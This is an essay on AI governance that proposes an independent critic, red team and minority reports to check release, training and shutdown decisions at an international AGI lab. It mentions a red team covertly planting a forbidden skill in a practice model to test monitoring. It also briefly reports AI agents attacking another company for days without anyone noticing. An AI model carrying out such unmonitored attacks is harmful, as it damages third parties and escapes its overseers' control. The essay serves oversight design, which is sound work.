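Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly owned a satellite network. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Releasing a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With the nine founders that Forethought suggests, any four could block a release. The only expert body in the plan is a committee that would rule, if necessary, on whether the project had reached AGI.

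Members would also own shares in this project and receive part of its profits. An earlier Forethought paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), bases its choice of Intelsat on the expectation that people will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. A council of shareholders might want an early release as much as the staff do, and a critic would then have to argue against both.

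*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a project in which the United States would make the decisions, while allies and companies could object or leave. It argues that including allies would still force the project to produce, share and discuss evidence, such as a risk assessment before each training run and an evaluation before each release. A critic could examine that evidence, but would probably be advising one government.

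*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) leaves two questions to future research, namely how an international AI institution should make its key decisions and how to bring technical expertise into its governing bodies. The fullest answer so far is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan for a mainly European lab. It proposes giving the members' representatives independent advisers so that the representatives don't rely too much on staff. Two expert boards would report to the representatives. One would audit the lab on strategic matters, without interference from management, and publish parts of its findings. The other would advise on which programmes to expand and which models to release.

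The second board, however, would also audit how well the lab followed safety rules that the board had helped the lab's leaders write. Neither board would be assigned to argue against proposals. The governance chapter has no rules on dissent, rights of reply, deadlines or checking advice against what later happened.

The main alternative to opposed experts is consensus. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests a Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the state of climate science for governments. This kind of commission would suit questions that change slowly, such as how AI systems might help someone make a weapon. A council voting on a particular model would also need to hear the disagreements that a consensus report tends to play down.

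In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union asked AI developers to admit independent evaluators and asked UN members to explore a new international institution, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. The United States, China and India did not sign the request.

### Who appoints and pays the critic

Under the simplest rule, the council appoints the critic by majority vote. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the members' representatives choose the first members of both expert boards. A critic appointed this way answers to the people who will use his advice. But a majority that wants a release can choose a lenient critic, and under Forethought's voting rules one government could make the choice alone unless the treaty counted it as a major decision.

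Letting a minority of members appoint him avoids this. Governments that distrust the lab have a strong incentive to find someone able and persistent, and the rest of the council will know which way he probably leans. The danger is a repeat of Team B, whose sponsors determined its conclusions by choosing its members.

An outside body, such as a group of national science academies, would have less of a political stake, but it would probably draw its experts from the same small field as the lab and might be slow. Critics could instead choose their own successors, subject to the representatives' approval, as Petropoulos and colleagues suggest for their auditing board. This would protect the board from political pressure but could also preserve one outlook for decades.

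Combining two of these rules would probably work best. An outside body could draw up a list of qualified people with a range of views, and any third of the members could appoint a critic from it for a fixed term. The doubters would get a critic they trusted, but they couldn't search beyond the list for the most extreme one.

The treaty should reserve a fixed share of the lab's budget for the critic, to be paid out by the council. The lab's managers should not control the critic's pay, and if governments had to pay for their own critics, only rich ones would have them. Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost of their lab at €30–35 billion over its first three years. One per cent of that would be at least €100 million a year, more than the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The share should include computing time, so that the critic does not have to ask the lab's staff for it.

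### What the critic may see

A critic who reads only the staff's reports can't leak much, but will miss whatever the reports leave out. To find it, the critic needs the test logs, private conversations with engineers, and access to the model without its safeguards.

Secrecy rules would hinder the critic even if the lab wanted to help. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, so few would know much about the whole project. A critic kept to one compartment could easily miss a danger that arose from combining two harmless-looking pieces of work. He would need to move between compartments, which would make him one of the best-informed people at the lab.

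The treaty should give the advocate full access from the start and let the lab ask the council for exceptions. If he had to apply for each log or interview, every refusal would delay him, and he might not know what to ask for. The council could read a list of the exceptions before each vote and judge how much they weakened his findings.

### Who speaks last, and what happens if they disagree

The models differ on who should speak first. Under cheap talk, a council that fears dangerous releases should hear the critic first, but when evidence takes effort to find, it can be cheaper to hear the staff first.

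A council could do both by separating the evidence from the recommendations. The staff would submit their evidence first, and the critic would add his own. He would then recommend a range of acceptable releases, the staff would reply, and he would have a short rebuttal. The rebuttal should not include new evidence, because the staff could no longer test it.

The founders have to decide what happens if the two sides still disagree and the council deadlocks. MAGIC would hold everything back until it had proof of safety. Petropoulos and colleagues would have a European Commission representative break ties, which would settle the matter but not make the decision better informed.

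If the council held back every model the critic objected to, he would have a veto. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and he objects to 80% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the council would hold back 8 dangerous ones and 27 safe ones. The veto is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 3.4 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. If his objection instead delayed the release for 30 days while a third expert checked the disputed point, each mistaken objection would do far less harm, and a critic who objected to everything would have much less power.

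The default should also depend on whether the council can reverse a release. It can withdraw a model that people use through the lab's own computers, so a limited release might be a reasonable default in that case, but it cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) after publishing them. Forethought would encrypt the weights, if that proves technically possible, and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This would prevent a deadlocked council from publishing the weights by accident or under pressure.

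### Dissenters, and a record of who was right

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned the public that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, two Anthropic researchers then wrote openly that AI could cause human extinction. They would have had to be more careful at MAGIC, where scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison and non-compete clauses barring them from similar projects after they left. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous would have to work out which warnings were legal and how to earn a living afterwards.

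A joint lab probably needs strict secrecy, so it should give dissenters a legal way to raise objections internally. The treaty could exempt anything an employee tells the critic or the council from the secrecy rules, and could lift the non-compete clause for anyone dismissed after dissenting. The lab could also borrow some staff from national institutes, with a guaranteed right to return, so that its managers could not end their careers.

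Signed dissents let ministers see whether the writer worked on the part of the model he criticises, but anonymous ones protect him better. The critic could learn the dissenter's name in confidence and confirm his expertise to the council. That works only in a large lab, since the managers of a team of five would soon guess who wrote the dissent.

The lab should also keep both sides' forecasts. Before each vote, the staff and the critic would give probabilities for the same list of events, such as outsiders defeating a safeguard within a month. A registrar who worked for neither would later score them. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example, the staff gave each of five safeguards a 20% chance of being defeated, the critic gave each 60%,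 and outsiders defeated three. The staff would average 0.40 and the critic 0.24, but someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The council could conclude that the staff were overconfident, but would have little evidence that the critic was skilled at forecasting.

On average, forecasters get their best Brier score by reporting what they really think, which removes some of the temptation to exaggerate. Forecasts about what a model will do after release can't be scored if the council never releases it, so the list should also include events inside the lab, such as what a later test will find. The registrar would have to leave out events that staff could influence.

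### Weeks: starting a large training run

Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run of 2027 will cost about $2.8 billion and the largest computing cluster $10.8 billion, though they warn that such figures are unreliable. If the cluster lasted four years, each idle week would waste about $52 million. An opposing brief would cost much less. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff on a £66 million budget, or at most £660,000 a year each. At that rate, ten people could write the brief in four weeks for about £500,000. The critic should therefore start while the staff are still planning the run, to avoid leaving the cluster idle.

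Members of a joint lab should have no trouble getting information about its training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that a joint project would have to tell them when a run would start, how long it would last, and what data and how much computing power it would use.

Before a new model exists, a red team can still test the previous model and the lab's ability to stop a training run. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that checking a system after training is too late because its abilities might improve rapidly during training. They want a way to abort a run when dangerous abilities appear. A red team could secretly teach a small practice model a forbidden skill and see whether the staff's monitoring caught it.

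A minority report would cost little at this stage because the dissenters already know the plan. Three engineers working on it for two weeks would cost under £80,000. But their doubts may still be vague, and managers who have promised ministers a new model will not welcome them.

The opposing brief is the most useful device for this decision, especially if it covers the conditions for stopping. Petropoulos and colleagues want the lab to agree in advance which events would trigger new checks. A council could approve a training run along with a list of test results that would pause it, and the critic could argue that the list was too short or the limits too loose. The council then wouldn't need a full debate at every stage of training.

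### Days: releasing a model

Builders usually want to release a model as soon as it is ready. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, so a red team that starts then will be too late. The lab would have to let testers work on unfinished versions during training and leave only the last checks for the end. A permanent team of twenty would cost about £13 million a year at the British rate. It would give the council new measurements, which neither a brief nor a minority report could supply in days.

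Ten people could write an opposing brief in five working days for about £130,000 if they had the red team's results. Otherwise, they would spend most of the week reading the staff's account.

Testers can also file a minority report within days if each has written down their own estimate before the final meeting. A tester who objects then only has to explain why their estimate differs from the majority's. Without that estimate, they would have to repeat tests and would miss the deadline.

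The council could also shorten the argument by voting on a limited release first. The staff would get early users, and the red team would get several more weeks before the council made a decision it could not undo.

### Hours: responding to an incident

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days in July 2026, and according to Common Dreams nobody knew until Hugging Face raised the alarm. A joint lab's council might also hear about an incident from its victim, and then have a few hours to decide whether to switch off the model.

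Nobody can write a useful brief in that time, but the critic can prepare by setting out in advance the case against keeping each model running and what evidence would make shutting it down the wrong response. A red team can rehearse with the staff beforehand, and one of its members, on call with direct access to the logs, could check the staff's account of the incident within an hour or two. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, or £3.3 million a year. An employee who disagrees with the staff's account could send the council two sentences immediately and a full minority report later.

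The council should then act first and hear the arguments afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for limiting AI, has a similar rule. Its technical body could make decisions quickly, but the United States and China could each veto them. A joint lab could similarly let its duty officer switch a model off for 72 hours. The council would hear from the staff and the critic during that time, and the model would restart at the end of it unless the council voted to keep it off.

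Forethought's plan would give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches for the project's computers. The switches are meant to protect against the United States seizing control, but a government might also use one in an emergency. If each of nine governments independently had a 2% chance per year of using its switch by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year would be 17%. A few idle days might be acceptable if the switches could stop a real attack quickly. Giving governments a direct line to the critic's tester would help them avoid some of these mistakes.

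| Decision | Opposing brief | Red team | Minority report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run (weeks) | In time if work begins during planning; about £500,000 | Can test the stopping procedure, but not the new model | In time; under £80,000 |
| Releasing a model (days) | In time if testers have already reported; about £130,000 | In time only with access during training; about £13 million a year | In time if testers recorded their estimates earlier |
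| Responding to an incident (hours) | Only if written beforehand | One tester on call; about £3.3 million a year | A short objection at once, the rest later |

These prices are rough because they all rest on one institute's budget and on team sizes chosen for illustration. They also leave out delay, which is the largest drawback.

### Delay while rivals advance

Abecassis and colleagues warn that slow consensus has hampered earlier joint projects, and Forethought lists bureaucracy that lets competitors get ahead as a drawback of its own plan. Opposing briefs would add another delay. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes that people around the world buy shares in AI companies, and argues that this would be more practical than a CERN- or Intelsat-style project, especially if AGI is close.

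How much a delay matters depends on whether the lab has rivals. MAGIC would have none if its worldwide ban held. Forethought wants its project to have at least a temporary monopoly so that it can slow down, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. Giving a critic four weeks would then use a little of the time the monopoly was meant to provide.

A bridge-power lab would be trying to catch up with American and Chinese companies and could tolerate much less delay. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the cost of the largest training runs grows 2.4 times a year, or about 7% every four weeks. On that measure, a lab that waited four weeks for its critic would fall another 7% behind, and more if its rivals also found better methods. The lab would avoid most of this delay if the critic worked while the staff were preparing. Joint projects can lose far more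 time for other reasons. The F-35 fighter, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* offers as a model for an allied AI project, is notorious for running late.

### Leaks

Every critic, tester and cleared outsider is another person who could sell or lose the lab's secrets, and critics who move between compartments know more of them than most. Governments already worry that bringing in allies would make spying easier. The same paper responds that the United States has shared highly sensitive intelligence with close allies for decades, and suggests putting the project's computers in the United States under American security.

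The best way to protect the lab's secrets is to have the critic work on site. He could run the model on the lab's own machines without holding a copy, and write his brief there. He could prepare a full version for ministers to read in a guarded room and a shorter one, without any technical recipe, for them to take home. Sending the full brief to a dozen capitals may be riskier than giving the critic access.

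Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret while 130,000 people worked on it. Soviet spies inside the project still passed on details of the bomb. These spies were among the scientists building it, which suggests that a small critic's office would add little to the risk the staff already pose.

### Too few critics

Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The number of potential outside critics may be smaller, because the figure includes people who have moved to American companies. The plan is also to attract as many of these researchers as possible to the joint lab, which would leave fewer outside to criticise it.

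The MAGIC proposal mentions that, instead of a single facility, the members could run fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. This would help because each lab could lend critics to the others, as the American weapons laboratories do. The proposal warns that this would make the project harder to secure and control, and it would also divide the computing power. Two labs would be enough for each to review the other, but after a few years of exchanging staff they might think alike.

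Samuel Marks, one of the two Anthropic researchers who spoke out in September, wrote that senior employees at AI companies are generally more concerned about the technology than junior ones. The joint lab's own staff might therefore include good critics who could spend a year in the critic's office and then return. But because they chose to build such systems, they would be unlikely to argue that the lab should not build the next one.

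### Critics who serve their governments

Petropoulos and colleagues worry that countries with influence over a lab's programmes would favour those that help their own industries. A critic could give them another way to do this. A government whose national AI company competed with the joint lab could appoint someone to find fault with each release and present the objections as caution.

Requiring a third of the members to agree on a critic would make this harder, because a single country couldn't appoint one. The council could also require each government to declare its stake in companies that would gain from a delay. The staff's right of reply would help too, since a government that quietly wanted a delay would have to give a technical reason, and the staff could answer it. If there were no critic, the government could vote no without giving a reason.

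National interests can sometimes help the council. Abecassis and colleagues note that a group of countries with different interests would find it harder than a single country to withhold a technology altogether. A member that expected to lose from a release might also pay for a search that nobody else would make. Its evidence could be sound whatever its motives, as long as an outside engineer could repeat the tests.

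### Governments that cannot read either side

A small country may have nobody who can follow a dispute about AI safety tests, so its minister may copy a larger ally's vote. This matters most under rules like Forethought's, where the eight founding members other than the United States would share only 15% of the votes, but any four of them could stop a release. If three of them copied a larger fourth member, that member would in effect hold a veto.

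The independent advisers that Petropoulos and colleagues describe would help, and small countries could share one. Every brief could also begin with one page that the staff and the critic write together, listing the facts they agree on, the facts they dispute, and a test that would settle each dispute. If the page also gave each side's estimates, a minister who understood nothing else could still see how far apart the two sides were, and could ask for a limited release until one side was proved wrong.
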